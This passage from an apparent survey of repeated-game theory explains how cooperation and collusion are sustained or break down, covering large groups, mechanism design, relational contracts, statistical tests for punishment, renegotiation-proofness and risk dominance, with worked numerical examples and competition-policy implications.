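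In 2007, Yuliy Sannikov and Andrzej Skrzypacz modelled a cartel of two firms that choose outputs every Δ units of time and see only a price that depends on total output and normally distributed noise. According to Wolitzky's summary, collusion becomes impossible in any perfect public equilibrium as Δ approaches 0. As in Green and Porter's cartel, the firms can't tell from a low price which of them overproduced. David Rahman showed in 2014 that firms can still collude in equilibria where they don't rely on public signals alone.

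If the interest rate falls while the period length Δ stays fixed, the punishment that the partners can threaten grows without limit and eventually suffices. But if Δ shrinks while the interest rate stays fixed, the punishment they need soon exceeds anything they can threaten. A cartel whose members can adjust output by the minute may therefore be less stable than one whose members set it once a quarter.

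### Large groups

David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow, but that a thousand people could not, because each would try to leave the work to the others. The folk theorem does not distinguish these cases, because it fixes the number of players and then lets the discount factor δ approach 1. If δ stays fixed while the group grows, cooperation can become impossible to sustain.

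Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, prove this with *differential privacy*, a measure that computer scientists devised to protect individuals in databases. Signals satisfy it with parameters ε and γ if, when one player changes action, the probability of any event rises from P to at most e^ε × P + γ. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then after every public history of a perfect public equilibrium, no player can gain more than

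(δ/(1 − δ)) × (ε + γ)

by deviating for one round. Continuation payoffs also lie between 0 and 1, so such a small change in the signals can lower a player's expected future by at most ε + γ.

For example, suppose a public report gives the actions of ten players chosen at random from a group of *n*. One player's action affects the report with probability 10/*n*, so ε is 0 and γ is 10/*n*. When δ is 0.99, players in a group of 100,000 must be within about 0.01 of their best one-round reply after every history. In a group of 1,000 the formula gives 0.99, which rules out almost nothing. Pai and colleagues show that firms in a market like Green and Porter's are also forced toward their best one-round replies as the number of firms grows, when the price depends on their average output.

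This limit has no square root because it covers every round, including one on which all the players' later payoffs depend. Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit is tighter because it covers only the average over play. Pai and colleagues see both good and bad in the collapse. Large groups lose cooperative outcomes that repetition might have sustained, but they also avoid outcomes worse than any one-shot equilibrium, and the one-shot equilibria predict their behavior better.

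Without noise, a single yes-or-no signal can be enough for a group of any size. If it tells everyone whether anybody defected, each player's defection is certain to show. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) adds a small, independent chance that each player's action misfires. In a large group, someone then nearly always appears to have defected, so one more defection changes the signal little. The paper measures the information in a signal by its *channel capacity* C, the most it can reduce uncertainty about individual results on average. Because the results are independent, the information about each player can't add up to more than C, so the average player's share is at most C/N in a group of N. If 1 − δ is much larger than C/N, the average player's action is close to a best one-round reply.

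A market price or the level of a fish stock carries roughly the same amount of information however many people affect it, so sustaining cooperation requires patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), to grow at least in proportion to the group. Ratings on a site such as eBay cover each seller separately, so the total information C grows with the number of players N, and a larger group doesn't need more patience. The result concerns the average temptation across players, so a market in which only one seller can cheat needs little information, even with thousands of buyers.

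Random audits are close to the best way to use scarce information. If each player's result becomes public with a probability proportional to C/N, a folk theorem holds as long as 1 − δ is much smaller than C/(N log N). This sufficient condition differs from the necessary one by only a factor of log N.

Punishing the whole group is far less effective than punishing individuals. Suppose N partners each get 2 when all work and 0 when all shirk, and a partner gains 1 by shirking. As before, each partner's own result is good 90 per cent of the time with effort and 80 per cent without. A general breakdown has to pass the same test as the cutoff for the noisy number. With ten partners, the group must react almost only when at least six results are bad in the same month, which happens about once in 7,000 months when everyone works. For such a rare punishment to deter shirking, 1/(1 − δ) must be in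 the thousands. It must be above a million with twenty partners and about 10²⁸ with a hundred. If each partner with a bad result instead pays the others a total of 10, a δ just above 0.8 is enough for a group of any size.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove in general that with this kind of noise, collective punishments work only if 1/(1 − δ) grows almost exponentially with the size of the group. They give the example of the government-backed federation that controls over 90 per cent of Canada's maple syrup. It monitors the sales of more than 7,000 producers and can fine violators or impound their syrup. These individual penalties, rather than fear of a price war, seem to keep producers in line.

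Collective punishment can work in large groups if someone sees each player's actions. Suppose each of N players meets a random, anonymous partner each round, sees exactly what that partner does, and cooperates until meeting a defector, then defects forever. Wolitzky notes that one defection spreads through the population almost exponentially, so the threat deters patient players even in quite large groups, provided (1 − δ) log N is small. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but a patient player who meets a defector early may prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread.

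The scheme also depends on everyone being willing to cooperate. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, suppose that some players never cooperate and that nobody knows exactly how many there are. Cooperation is then impossible in large anonymous groups. Even if players can identify each other, it is still impossible when (1 − δ)√N is large. Communities can avoid this by splitting into smaller groups, but they then lose some of the gains from trading with everyone else.

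## Using the multiplicity to design rules and agreements

The players' patience and information determine which outcomes they can sustain, but not which of these occurs. Sometimes one person can influence the outcome, such as a lawyer drafting a partnership agreement, an official writing auction rules, or the organiser of a cartel. What that person needs depends on whether the players will follow a suggestion.

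If the players will follow the equilibrium the designer proposes, one good equilibrium is enough. The lawyer can write the tolerant grim trigger into the agreement, and a partner who expects the other to follow it has no reason to do anything else. Economists call this *partial implementation*. If the players might settle on something else, the designer needs rules under which every equilibrium is good, which is *full implementation*. The partnership doesn't meet this requirement at any δ, because constant shirking is always an equilibrium.

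Repetition helps with the first task because it makes payoffs near (2, 2) achievable. It makes the second harder because rules that have only good equilibria when people use them once can also have bad ones when the same people use them repeatedly.

### Good rules that repetition spoils

In implementation theory, a *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns people's messages into an outcome. The designer has a target outcome for each state of the world, but only the participants know the current state.

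Eric Maskin showed that the crucial condition for a mechanism used once is *monotonicity*. If the participants report the wrong state and so get the wrong outcome, at least one of them must prefer some alternative that they would not have preferred had the report been true. The mechanism can then let that person object and receive the alternative, without tempting anyone to object to a true report.

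Lee and Sabourian (2011), in *Efficient Repeated Implementation*, study what happens when the state changes at random from round to round. One of their examples has three people, three options and two states. Each cell lists the payoffs of persons 1, 2 and 3:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Option a** | 4, 2, 2 | 3, 1, 2 |
| **Option b** | 0, 3, 3 | 0, 4, 4 |
| **Option c** | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 2, 3 |

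The target is *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2. Under Maskin's mechanism, a unanimous report produces the target for the reported state. A lone objector can get a different option only if, in the state the others reported, that option would be no better for them than the target. If all three would otherwise report state 2 when the state is 1, person 3 can object, ask for *c* and get 4 instead of 3. Honest reporting is the only equilibrium when they play once.

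Now suppose they play forever and report state 2 in every round, so that *b* always happens. Person 1 would prefer *a* but can't get it by asking, because person 1 also prefers *a* in state 2, so the request wouldn't prove that the report is false. Person 2 gets a favourite option in both states. Person 3 could gain 1 by asking for *c* in state 1, but the others would then return to honest reports permanently. If the two states are equally likely, that would lower person 3's average from 3.5 to 3, so person 3 stays quiet if δ is at least 2/3. Persons 2 and 3 then in effect control the rules, and person 1 is worse off.

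### Raising everyone's floor

The published paper's main result is that, with minor qualifications, full implementation is possible in the repeated problem if and only if the target is efficient for the participants, so monotonicity is no longer required.

A folk-theorem argument shows that efficiency is necessary, at least when people are patient. If some mixture of the target's own outcomes gives every participant more than the target does, they can get it by coordinating to misreport the state. If anyone deviates, they all return to the honest equilibrium, which is worse for everyone.

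To show that an efficient target is enough when there are at least three participants, Lee and Sabourian let the rules depend on what happened before. In each round everyone reports the state and a whole number. The outcome is the target for the state that all, or all but one, report. The numbers determine what happens next:

1. If everyone says zero, the same rules apply in the next round.
2. If exactly one person says a positive number, the game ends for practical purposes. From then on that person gets a fixed sequence of rounds, choosing the outcome in some and accepting a poor one in others, that is worth exactly their target payoff.
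3. If two or more say positive numbers, whoever named the highest chooses every outcome from then on.

A participant who expects less than the target payoff from the next round on can say 1 today and get the target payoff instead, so in equilibrium nobody's continuation payoff is ever below the target. Since the target is efficient, nobody can get more than it unless somebody else gets less, so everyone gets exactly the target. In folk theorem terms, the designer has raised the worst payoff that a player can be forced to accept until the individually rational set shrinks to a single point.

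The construction needs a δ above 1/2, since at lower values a sequence built from two kinds of round can't produce every payoff exactly. It also leaves the first round unprotected, because players have no earlier round in which to object. A preliminary round in which people only name numbers would fix that. The contest over the highest number is harder to defend as a practical rule, because it relies on there being no upper limit, so that somebody can always outbid a rival. *Complexity and Repeated Implementation* (Lee and Sabourian, 2015) replaces it with simple finite mechanisms. With minor qualifications, every subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomising then produces the right choice at every history, and everyone prefers such an equilibrium to any that involves randomising.

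All of this assumes that the designer controls the outcomes and can commit to the rules in advance. That assumption fits an auction house or a procurement agency better than the partnership, where nobody can promise an unhappy partner 2 a month.

### Rewarding whoever breaks ranks

Requiring efficiency for the participants is awkward for a designer whose interests differ from theirs. *Repeated Nash implementation* (Mezzetti and Renou, 2017) shows that this requirement matters only when the participants are patient and there is no known last round. The paper's condition, *dynamic monotonicity*, is necessary and almost sufficient for implementation with any horizon and any δ. It requires that, for every coordinated lie, some participant can at some point raise an objection that benefits them if the others are lying but not if the others are honest. The benefit can come immediately or in later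 rounds, and the objection can come before the lie.

In one of their examples, a seller offers a good in each of two periods. Each good is equally likely to be worth 10 or 14 to the buyer, and the goal is for the buyer always to pay the true value. With a single period, no mechanism can achieve this. Both sides may report that a good worth 14 is worth 10. The buyer then gets a discount, and any objection that would make the buyer better off would also do so if the good really were worth 10. The seller cares only about the price, so the seller's preferences provide no evidence of quality.

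With two periods, the rules can let the seller object in the first period to the pair's plan for the second. A seller who objects sells the second good for 11, whatever its quality. Sellers expect 12 from honest reports and 10 from always calling the good a 10, so they would accept a plan to report honestly but object to a plan to lie, which rules out lying in period two.

In their other example, a principal assigns two experts to one of two tasks, only one of which is worth doing. Doing the right task together costs each expert 1, which the wage just covers. The wrong task costs nothing, so the experts would like to say that it is the right one and keep the wage. The principal can ask each expert separately which task is right, and pay more when they disagree, so that their payoffs are:

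| | Expert 2 tells the truth | Expert 2 lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1 tells the truth** | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| **Expert 1 lies** | −1, 2 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which lying is the cooperative action, and the principal wants cooperation to fail. If the arrangement has a known last round, cooperation fails by backward induction. Otherwise, grim trigger sustains lying whenever the discount factor δ is at least 1/2.

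The principal can do better by changing the future rules after an objection. Suppose an expert who disputes the report has to do the reported task alone, for a wage and a future payoff that the principal chooses. The task costs the objector 3 if the report was true and nothing if it was a lie. This package must be worth no more than 0 to an expert objecting to the truth, and more than 1 to an expert objecting to a permanent lie, since the lie pays 1. The two values differ by 3(1 − δ), so a suitable package exists only if δ is below 2/3, and experts more patient than that will collude under any rules.

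### Promises that no court enforces

Most agreements between firms and their workers or suppliers involve less control than this. A *self-enforcing* or *relational* contract contains promises that no court could verify. Each side keeps its promises only because the relationship is worth more to it than the money it would save by breaking them.

Suppose a worker's effort costs 1 a month, adds 3 to the employer's expected revenue, and raises the chance of a good result from 80 to 90 per cent. The worker makes the effort only if a good result pays at least 10 more than a bad one. The employer can promise a bonus of 10 and set the basic salary to divide the gain of 2 a month between them. If the employer withholds the bonus, it saves 10, but the worker never makes the effort again.

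If the employer keeps the entire gain, not paying the bonus means losing 2 a month from the next month on, which is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) when the bonus is due. Paying is worthwhile if this is at least 10, so δ must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. Dividing the gain differently doesn't change this threshold. If each side gets half, the employer will pay only half as large a bonus, but the worker now has something to lose too and will accept an equal deduction after a bad result. The difference between the highest and lowest monthly pay can never exceed what the relationship is worth to both sides together.

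Whether the promise holds depends on how much more the two get from the relationship than they could get elsewhere. If they could separate and still get 1.5 of the 2, only 0.5 a month would be at stake, and δ would have to be at least about 0.95. A designer who makes new partners easier to find can therefore make it harder for current partners to trust each other.

Jonathan Levin's 2003 analysis of relational contracts covered parties who are indifferent to risk and can pay each other. They lose nothing by using the same terms in every round, because a payment today can replace any promise of a better or worse future. The terms have to change over time if only the employer sees the result, because the employer would otherwise call every result bad to save the bonus. The employer can be trusted only if a bad report leaves the employer exactly as well off as a good one. The worker still has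 to be 10 worse off after a bad report, so the report must reduce their combined gains by 10, for instance by ending the relationship with some probability. Bad results occur in one month out of ten even when the worker never shirks, so the expected gain from the relationship falls from 2 to 1 a month, the same loss the partners suffered under the tolerant grim trigger.

### Testing before punishing

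Written rules for noisy evidence are often statistical tests. Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, study when such tests can support cooperation. Their players agree to randomise among actions in fixed proportions. Monitoring of actions is perfect, but players cannot see the probabilities behind each other's actions. They cooperate until a test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is keeping to the agreed proportions, and then play a one-shot equilibrium for ever.

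In the *anytime* version, the test runs continuously. Suppose the two partners agree that each will take a month off at random 20 per cent of the time. Each partner has a score that starts at 1. After every month, the score is multiplied by the other partner's estimate, based on past behavior, of how likely the observed action was, divided by how likely it should have been under the agreement. An honest partner's score can't rise on average, so the chance that it ever exceeds 40 is at most 1 in 40. If punishment starts only when a score exceeds 40, the chance of ever wrongly punishing either partner is at most 5 per cent, however long they play.

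A partner who stops working from the start is caught quickly, as the score is 31 after three idle months and 125 after four. If the partner first keeps to the agreement for 100 months, taking 20 of them off, the score falls to 0.1 and the estimated share of months off settles near the agreed 20 per cent. The partner can then be idle for 20 months in a row before the score passes 40 in the 21st. For this reason, Capitaine and colleagues prove only that the anytime version deters people who deviate in the same way in every round. It yields an approximate Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one.

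The *batch* version divides play into blocks and judges each block separately by comparing the observed proportions with the agreed ones. Good behavior in earlier blocks cannot offset a later deviation, so the rule deters every kind of deviation. With a small allowance for unlikely histories, it is approximately subgame perfect. However, every block carries a chance of a false alarm. Because that chance never goes away, honest players are certain to punish each other eventually, even if it is small. If the chance is 1 per cent a block, honest players have a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 blocks. The eventual punishment barely lowers their payoffs if it is far enough in the future to be heavily discounted.

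The guarantee holds only for extremely patient players. With two players, two actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula for the block length gives about 1.1 million rounds. A block would last about 3,000 years at one round a day, and the discount factor δ would have to be within a few billionths of 1. The formula comes from a worst-case proof, so much shorter blocks may work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

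Capitaine and colleagues offer two examples of enforcement by test. Auditors predict a firm's accounts from trends or regressions and investigate figures that don't fit. In professional sport, the Athlete Biological Passport tracks an athlete's blood and other markers over time to check whether the pattern fits natural variation. The anytime version seems the better model for sport, where wrongly punishing an honest person is a serious injustice, though an athlete with a long clean record would then have the most room to cheat. Both examples are also more favorable than the theory, because auditors and anti-doping agencies sanction one offender, while the players in the model punish by giving up cooperation altogether, which hurts everyone.

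### Keeping the results secret

A designer who sees the signals can also decide whether to share them. A worker who learns in June that she has already met the year's target, or can no longer reach it, has no reason to work for the rest of the year. Hiding the signals removes such opportunities to deviate, because a worker who doesn't know her progress has to keep trying.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, measure how much patient players gain from this. They compare how fast the loss from imperfect monitoring vanishes as δ approaches 1 when everybody sees the signal and when only a mediator does. Their comparison covers games in which the signals distinguish one player's deviation from another's.

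When players have finitely many actions, the loss with public signals shrinks in proportion to √(1 − δ). Hiding the signals can reduce it further by a factor of at most √(−log(1 − δ)), apart from a constant that depends on the game. That factor is about 2 when δ is 0.99 and about 3 when δ is 0.9999. When actions and payoffs vary smoothly, hiding the signals reduces the loss by at most a constant factor. In a standard model of an employer and a risk-averse worker, the loss is the same to a first approximation whether or not the signals are hidden, and it depends on how costly a little more effort is and how much the signal reveals about effort.

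The gain is small because two effects nearly cancel. A mediator who judges a hundred rounds together has much better evidence than one who judges each round alone. But a single verdict then has to provide the incentive for all hundred rounds, so the reward or punishment has to be large. Players can shift small amounts of future payoff from one to another with little loss, as in the disc argument for patient partners, but large shifts reach the limits of what is feasible and waste payoff.

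Earlier work had found large gains from secrecy. In Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1987 model, a worker makes an effort over many periods and consumes only at the end. As the number of periods grows, the employer's profit gets close to the ideal under secrecy but stays well short of it with feedback. After the last period there is no future payoff to reduce or increase, so the drawback of large punishments doesn't count against secrecy. Secrecy also brings large gains in other cases, such as Sannikov and Skrzypacz's cartel, where, as in the partnership with one result a month, the signal can't show who cheated. A manager therefore has most to gain from withholding feedback on a one-off project, or in a team whose members can only be punished together. Sugaya and Wolitzky also note that their result concerns very patient players, and that secrecy can bring large gains at a fixed δ. They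 don't count the practical benefits of feedback, such as learning to do the job better.

### What a harsher punishment adds

Adding a punishment to a game can create good equilibria as well as bad ones. A bad one appears in the version of the partnership where either partner can pull out for a month, leaving both with −2. Both pulling out forever is then an equilibrium at any δ, so the worst equilibrium payoff falls from 0 to −2.

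But the same threat makes cooperation easier. When the partners see each other's actions and punish for ever, the lowest δ that deters shirking is

(best one-round payoff − agreed payoff)/(best one-round payoff − punishment payoff).

This is (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3 without the new option and (3 − 2)/(3 + 2) = 1/5 with it. Between those two values, lasting cooperation is possible only with the new option.

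The effect is larger when the partners see only noisy results. These are the lowest workable values of δ for partners who always act alike, with the probabilities used earlier:

| | Payoff while cooperating | Punishment worth 0 | Punishment worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Partners see actions** | 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| **Partners punish after any bad month** | 1 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| **Partners punish only after a disastrous month** | 1.8 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

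Harsher punishment doesn't change the payoff in any row, because the partners carry it out proportionately less often. But it lets partners with a δ of 0.85 cooperate and earn 1.8 each, which they couldn't do under the milder punishment.

The claim does hold for partners who were already patient enough. For partners with a δ of 0.95, the new option only adds bad equilibria, including some in which one partner permanently exploits the other. Suppose player 1 works alone every month under the threat that both will otherwise pull out. Player 1 gets −1 a month by complying, while refusing would bring 0 once and −2 every month after that, so player 1 complies if δ is at least 1/2.

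The partners can both end up worse off even when neither exploits the other. If shirking lowers the chance of a good month only from 0.9 to 0.86, deterring it loses more through false alarms than the work produces. But when the partners are patient and can threaten to pull out, they can still be stuck in an equilibrium where both work until a chance bad month makes them pull out for good. Each then averages −0.5, less than the 0 they would get from never working. The 100-degree setting in the prison with the dials was the same kind of threat.

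If players are too impatient to cooperate without the threat of a harsh punishment, a designer who can tell them which equilibrium to follow should want that punishment to be available. If the designer can't tell them which equilibrium to follow, he or she should worry about who will use the threat, and for what.

### Cartels

A cartel's organiser faces the same problems as the lawyer who drafts the partnership agreement, but solutions that help the cartel's members hurt their customers. Like the principal with the two experts, the competition authority needs every equilibrium to be competitive, and patient firms always have equilibria that are not. Leniency programmes, which spare the first member to confess, follow the logic of Mezzetti and Renou's examples by rewarding a member that defects from the group.

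How communication helps firms depends on which information they lack. In Athey and Bagwell's *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks* (2004), firms see each other's prices but not each other's costs. An ideal cartel would keep the price high and let the firm with the lowest cost make the sales. This requires firms to report their costs truthfully, but a firm with high costs is tempted to claim low ones to get a larger share of the market.

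One remedy is to make announcing a low cost reduce a firm's later profits. Suppose two firms charge customers 10, and each has a cost of 2 or 6 with equal probability, redrawn every round. In odd rounds they announce their costs, and the firm that announces the lower cost serves the whole market. If they announce the same cost, they split it. In even rounds they announce nothing, and the firm that won the previous round gets only 10 per cent of the market. After a tie, each gets half.

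If we ignore discounting, a firm that claims a low cost gains 50 percentage points of market share now and loses 40 points in the next round, when its expected margin is 6. A high-cost firm has a margin of 4 now, so lying earns it 2 now and loses it 2.4 later. A low-cost firm has a margin of 8, so telling the truth earns it 4 now and loses it 2.4 later. Both firms therefore report honestly, and their joint profit averages 6.5 a round instead of 6. Customers pay 10 in every round, so they get none of the saving. Athey and Bagwell show that more elaborate schemes can reach the ideal if the firms are patient enough relative to how long cost differences last.

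If costs never change, this scheme saves nothing. A high-cost firm's margin is still 4 in the next round, so it takes a penalty of 50 points to deter lying. The high-cost firm then serves the entire market in every even round, which cancels the saving from the odd ones. Athey and Bagwell prove that if costs are permanent, firms are patient and the distribution of costs meets a certain condition, no scheme beats the simple one in which all firms charge the highest price customers will pay and share the market equally. That scheme needs no announcements, so a ban on talking would not help these customers.

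Talk can matter much more when firms can't see each other's prices, as in Stigler's market with secret discounts. In 2016, Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed that, for a given δ and under some conditions, firms that tell each other their sales can collude almost perfectly, while firms that don't talk fall well short in every equilibrium. Sales figures are noisy, but they move together when firms charge similar prices. If one firm secretly cuts its price, its sales stop moving with the others', and the firms can detect this only by comparing reports.

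Competition authorities restrict such exchanges roughly as this reasoning suggests. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat the exchange of firms' intended prices as a restriction of competition in itself, without proof that prices rose. They are less strict about aggregated or old data. Aggregated data is a garbling of individual data that removes the evidence pointing to a particular firm, so the members can punish only through price wars.

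However, Sugaya and Wolitzky showed in 2018 that firms operating in several markets can sometimes collude better if they keep information from each other, since a firm that doesn't know how the others are doing has fewer good opportunities to cheat. An authority that forces secrecy on an industry therefore needs to know whether information mainly helps the firms detect cheating or choose when to cheat.

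## Ways of narrowing down the equilibria

A lawyer or a cartel organiser can recommend an equilibrium, but a competition authority judging whether an industry is likely to collude has to predict which one the firms will choose, and the folk theorem gives it little help. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) quotes Jean Tirole's description of the multiplicity of equilibria as "an embarrassment of riches" as typical of the criticism. Any finite sequence of actions by patient players fits some equilibrium, so no record of what two patient partners did could refute the theory.

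The theory rules out more outcomes when players are less patient or less well informed. Partners with a δ below 1/3 can't both work every month in equilibrium, even if they see each other's actions. In the prisoner's dilemma with signals that are right 55 per cent of the time, nobody cooperates in any equilibrium if δ is below about 0.83. Evidence could contradict both predictions. But a forecaster who expects more cooperation when δ rises from 0.4 to 0.9 is adding an assumption, because partners who shirk every month at 0.4 can go on doing so at 0.9. The criteria below are attempts to supply that assumption.

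### Punishments that the players would call off

Suppose a bad month has just ended cooperation under the tolerant grim trigger. Both partners now expect 0, down from 1 at the start of the month. One of them might suggest starting again, and the other would have no reason to refuse. But if both foresee this, they have nothing to lose from a bad month, so they shirk from the start.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never leads to two continuation payoffs such that both players prefer one to the other. They study games with observed actions, but the test also makes sense for public signals. Partners who always act alike have equal payoffs, so if a good month and a bad month lead to different continuation payoffs, both partners prefer the same one. The test therefore requires the same continuation payoff after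 every signal, which removes the partners' incentive to work.

Partners who take turns working alone pass the test, because whatever one loses the other gains. Each gets a payoff of 1, the same as under the tolerant grim trigger, and they need less patience. A forecaster who expects partners to renegotiate should therefore predict uneven workloads and no breakdowns.

When the partners see each other's actions, an offender can atone by working alone for a month before both go back to work. A partner who shirks gains 1 now and loses 3 next month, so shirking is unprofitable if δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger. Refusing to atone also gains 1 and only postpones the penance, so it is unprofitable under the same condition. The injured partner gets 3 during the penance month and wouldn't agree to skip it. Farrell and Maskin use this punishment to show that every payoff combination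 in the kite that gives both partners more than 0 can pass the test if the partners are patient.

Renegotiation rules out more outcomes in other games. Two firms with no costs that face a price of 2 minus their total output can earn at most 1 between them. Without renegotiation, patient firms can divide that profit in any way that leaves both with something. If they can renegotiate, each needs more than 1/9 of it, because no punishment that its rival would want to carry out could deter a firm with a smaller share. If the firms choose prices instead of quantities, each needs about 32 per cent. In a variant of stone-scissors-paper where a tie gives both players 0 and a win gives 1, only the one-shot equilibrium survives, with 1/3 each, although the players could average 1/2 by taking turns to win. This is because a player who is being punished can always get at least as much as the punisher,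 so no punishment hurts one player while rewarding the other.

Such a complete collapse is unusual. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that almost every finite two-player game has an efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test when players are patient. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, gave a counterexample to one step in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's characterisation and supplied a correct proof under slightly stronger conditions.

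The weak test does not remove the equilibrium in which both partners always shirk, because that equilibrium has only one continuation payoff and so there is nothing to compare. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a *strongly* renegotiation-proof equilibrium as a weakly renegotiation-proof one that no other improves on for both players at any point. For patient partners who see each other's actions, this leaves only efficient payoffs, but the split of the gains can still be anything from nearly (8/3, 0) to nearly (0, 8/3). Some games have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium, including the game between the two firms that choose prices when δ is close to 1.

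Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently arrived at the weak test and proposed a stronger one that some group of equilibria always passes. Under the stronger test, a group survives an objection if the alternative is itself open to objection through a chain of such comparisons. For some intermediate values of δ in the prisoner's dilemma, only cyclic behavior passes.

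David Pearce objected to the weak test itself. Partners who call off a punishment need a new arrangement, which must also contain punishments if it is to deter shirking. Pearce therefore allows a punishment unless some other workable arrangement never lets payoffs fall that low. For partners who act alike, with the usual probabilities and a δ of 0.95, any arrangement that ever induces work must sometimes bring their payoff down to 0.47 or less. Threatening a payoff of 0 is then too harsh, but Pearce's criterion allows a threat of about fifteen months of shirking, which lowers the payoff to 0.47. At a δ of 0.99 the payoff has to fall only to 0.90, which takes about eleven months. The tolerant grim trigger therefore fails both criteria, but Pearce's allows a milder version with the same payoff of 1.

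Which of these is right depends on what happens when one player proposes to forget the past, which the early definitions leave out. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, by Safronov and Strulovici, models the proposal as a move in the game. Players can then deter a proposal with continuation play that harms the proposer and rewards whoever refuses, so two equilibria can coexist even when both players prefer the same one. Miller and Watson also model the negotiation and find that cooperation depends on how the players would behave if they failed to agree. Games with three or more players also have a problem that Farrell and Maskin acknowledge, which is that two players might renegotiate without the rest.

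All of this assumes that the players can talk. Barbara McCutcheon argued in 1997 that antitrust law may therefore help some cartels, because firms that find it costly to meet can't easily call off a price war.

### The safer choice

Even partners who would both like to cooperate may doubt each other. Grim trigger is an equilibrium in the partnership from a δ of 1/3, but that calculation assumes that each partner is certain the other uses it. Suppose instead that each thinks the other will either use grim trigger or always shirk. With observed actions, a partner's average payoffs are:

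| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Use grim trigger** | 2 | −(1 − δ) |
| **Always shirk** | 3(1 − δ) | 0 |

If the other uses grim trigger with probability *x*, using it too is at least as good when

2*x* − (1 − *x*)(1 − δ) ≥ 3*x*(1 − δ),

which simplifies to *x* ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ). At a δ of 1/3 the right side is 1, so any doubt at all makes shirking better. At 0.4 a partner has to be 75 per cent sure, at 0.75 only 17 per cent, and at 0.9 less than 6 per cent.

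John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *risk dominance* criterion selects, in a symmetric choice like this one, the strategy that does better when the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy. Setting *x* to 1/2 gives a threshold of δ = 1/2. When δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, cooperation is an equilibrium, but always shirking is risk dominant.

The lone worker's payoff of −1 matters here, although it had no effect on the threshold of 1/3. If it were −3, grim trigger would still be an equilibrium at discount factors of 1/3 and above, but it would be the safer choice only at 2/3 and above. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derive a higher threshold of this kind from axioms that a selection rule should satisfy. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, reach the same threshold by measuring how risky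 a cooperative equilibrium is compared with always defecting. Spagnolo and Blonski (2001) had found that always defecting is the safer choice for a large range of payoffs and discount factors at which cooperation is an equilibrium. Their examples include collusion between two firms that choose quantities.

Noise makes cooperation riskier still. Suppose the partners see only whether each month was good, and use ordinary grim trigger. Two such partners get 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ*p*) each. Against a partner who always shirks, one who uses grim trigger gets −(1 − δ)/(1 − δ*q*), and the shirker gets 3(1 − δ)/(1 − δ*q*). At even odds, grim trigger is at least as good if

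δ(2*p* − *q*) ≥ 1,

whereas it is an equilibrium if δ(3*p* − 2*q*) ≥ 1. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.77 and 0.59. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, 2*p* − *q* is exactly 1, so grim trigger is never the safer choice, however patient the partners are. The tolerant version does worse. It punishes only just enough to deter a partner who is certain that the other is using it, so the slightest doubt tips the balance towards shirking. The forgiveness that raises the payoff from 0.69 to 1 at a δ of 0.95 uses up the margin that would have protected cooperation against doubt.

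Risk dominance is easy to apply because it compares only two strategies, but it doesn't determine which cooperative strategy to compare with shirking. The partners might consider tit-for-tat, a month of penance or taking turns. It also doesn't account for what they might say to each other. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a different critical discount factor for players who can talk before choosing their strategies. Experiments can test how well these thresholds predict what people do.

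### What a population would learn

The calculation of *x* can also describe a population. Suppose people meet in pairs for long partnerships, nearly all of them always shirk, and strategies that earn more spread. Newcomers who use grim trigger lose a little against the majority but gain a lot against each other, so they earn more on average than the shirkers once their share of the population exceeds (1 − δ)/(2δ). That share is about half of one per cent when δ is 0.99.

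In 1990 Fudenberg and Maskin studied the limiting case, in which players don't discount and occasionally make mistakes that both can see. Mistakes matter because they expose parts of a strategy that would otherwise never be used. Suppose the members of a population work in odd months and shirk in even ones, for an average payoff of 1, and shirk forever after any departure from this pattern. Without mistakes, a newcomer who tried to do better would be punished forever. With mistakes, some pairs end up shirking forever by accident, and a newcomer in such a pair can work for one month as a signal. If the other player gives the same signal, the two cooperate from then on. If not, the newcomer goes back to shirking. The signal is safe because the incumbents have no worse punishment left to impose and one lost month doesn't affect a long-run average. Newcomers therefore do as well against incumbents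 as incumbents do, and better against each other.

Fudenberg and Maskin concluded that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma only efficient strategies are evolutionarily stable. Their argument requires strategies of finite complexity, since otherwise there may be no worst situation, in which a player can signal without lowering their payoff. One strategy that survives is to work if both players did the same thing last month and shirk if they didn't. After a mistake, both players shirk for one month and then work again.

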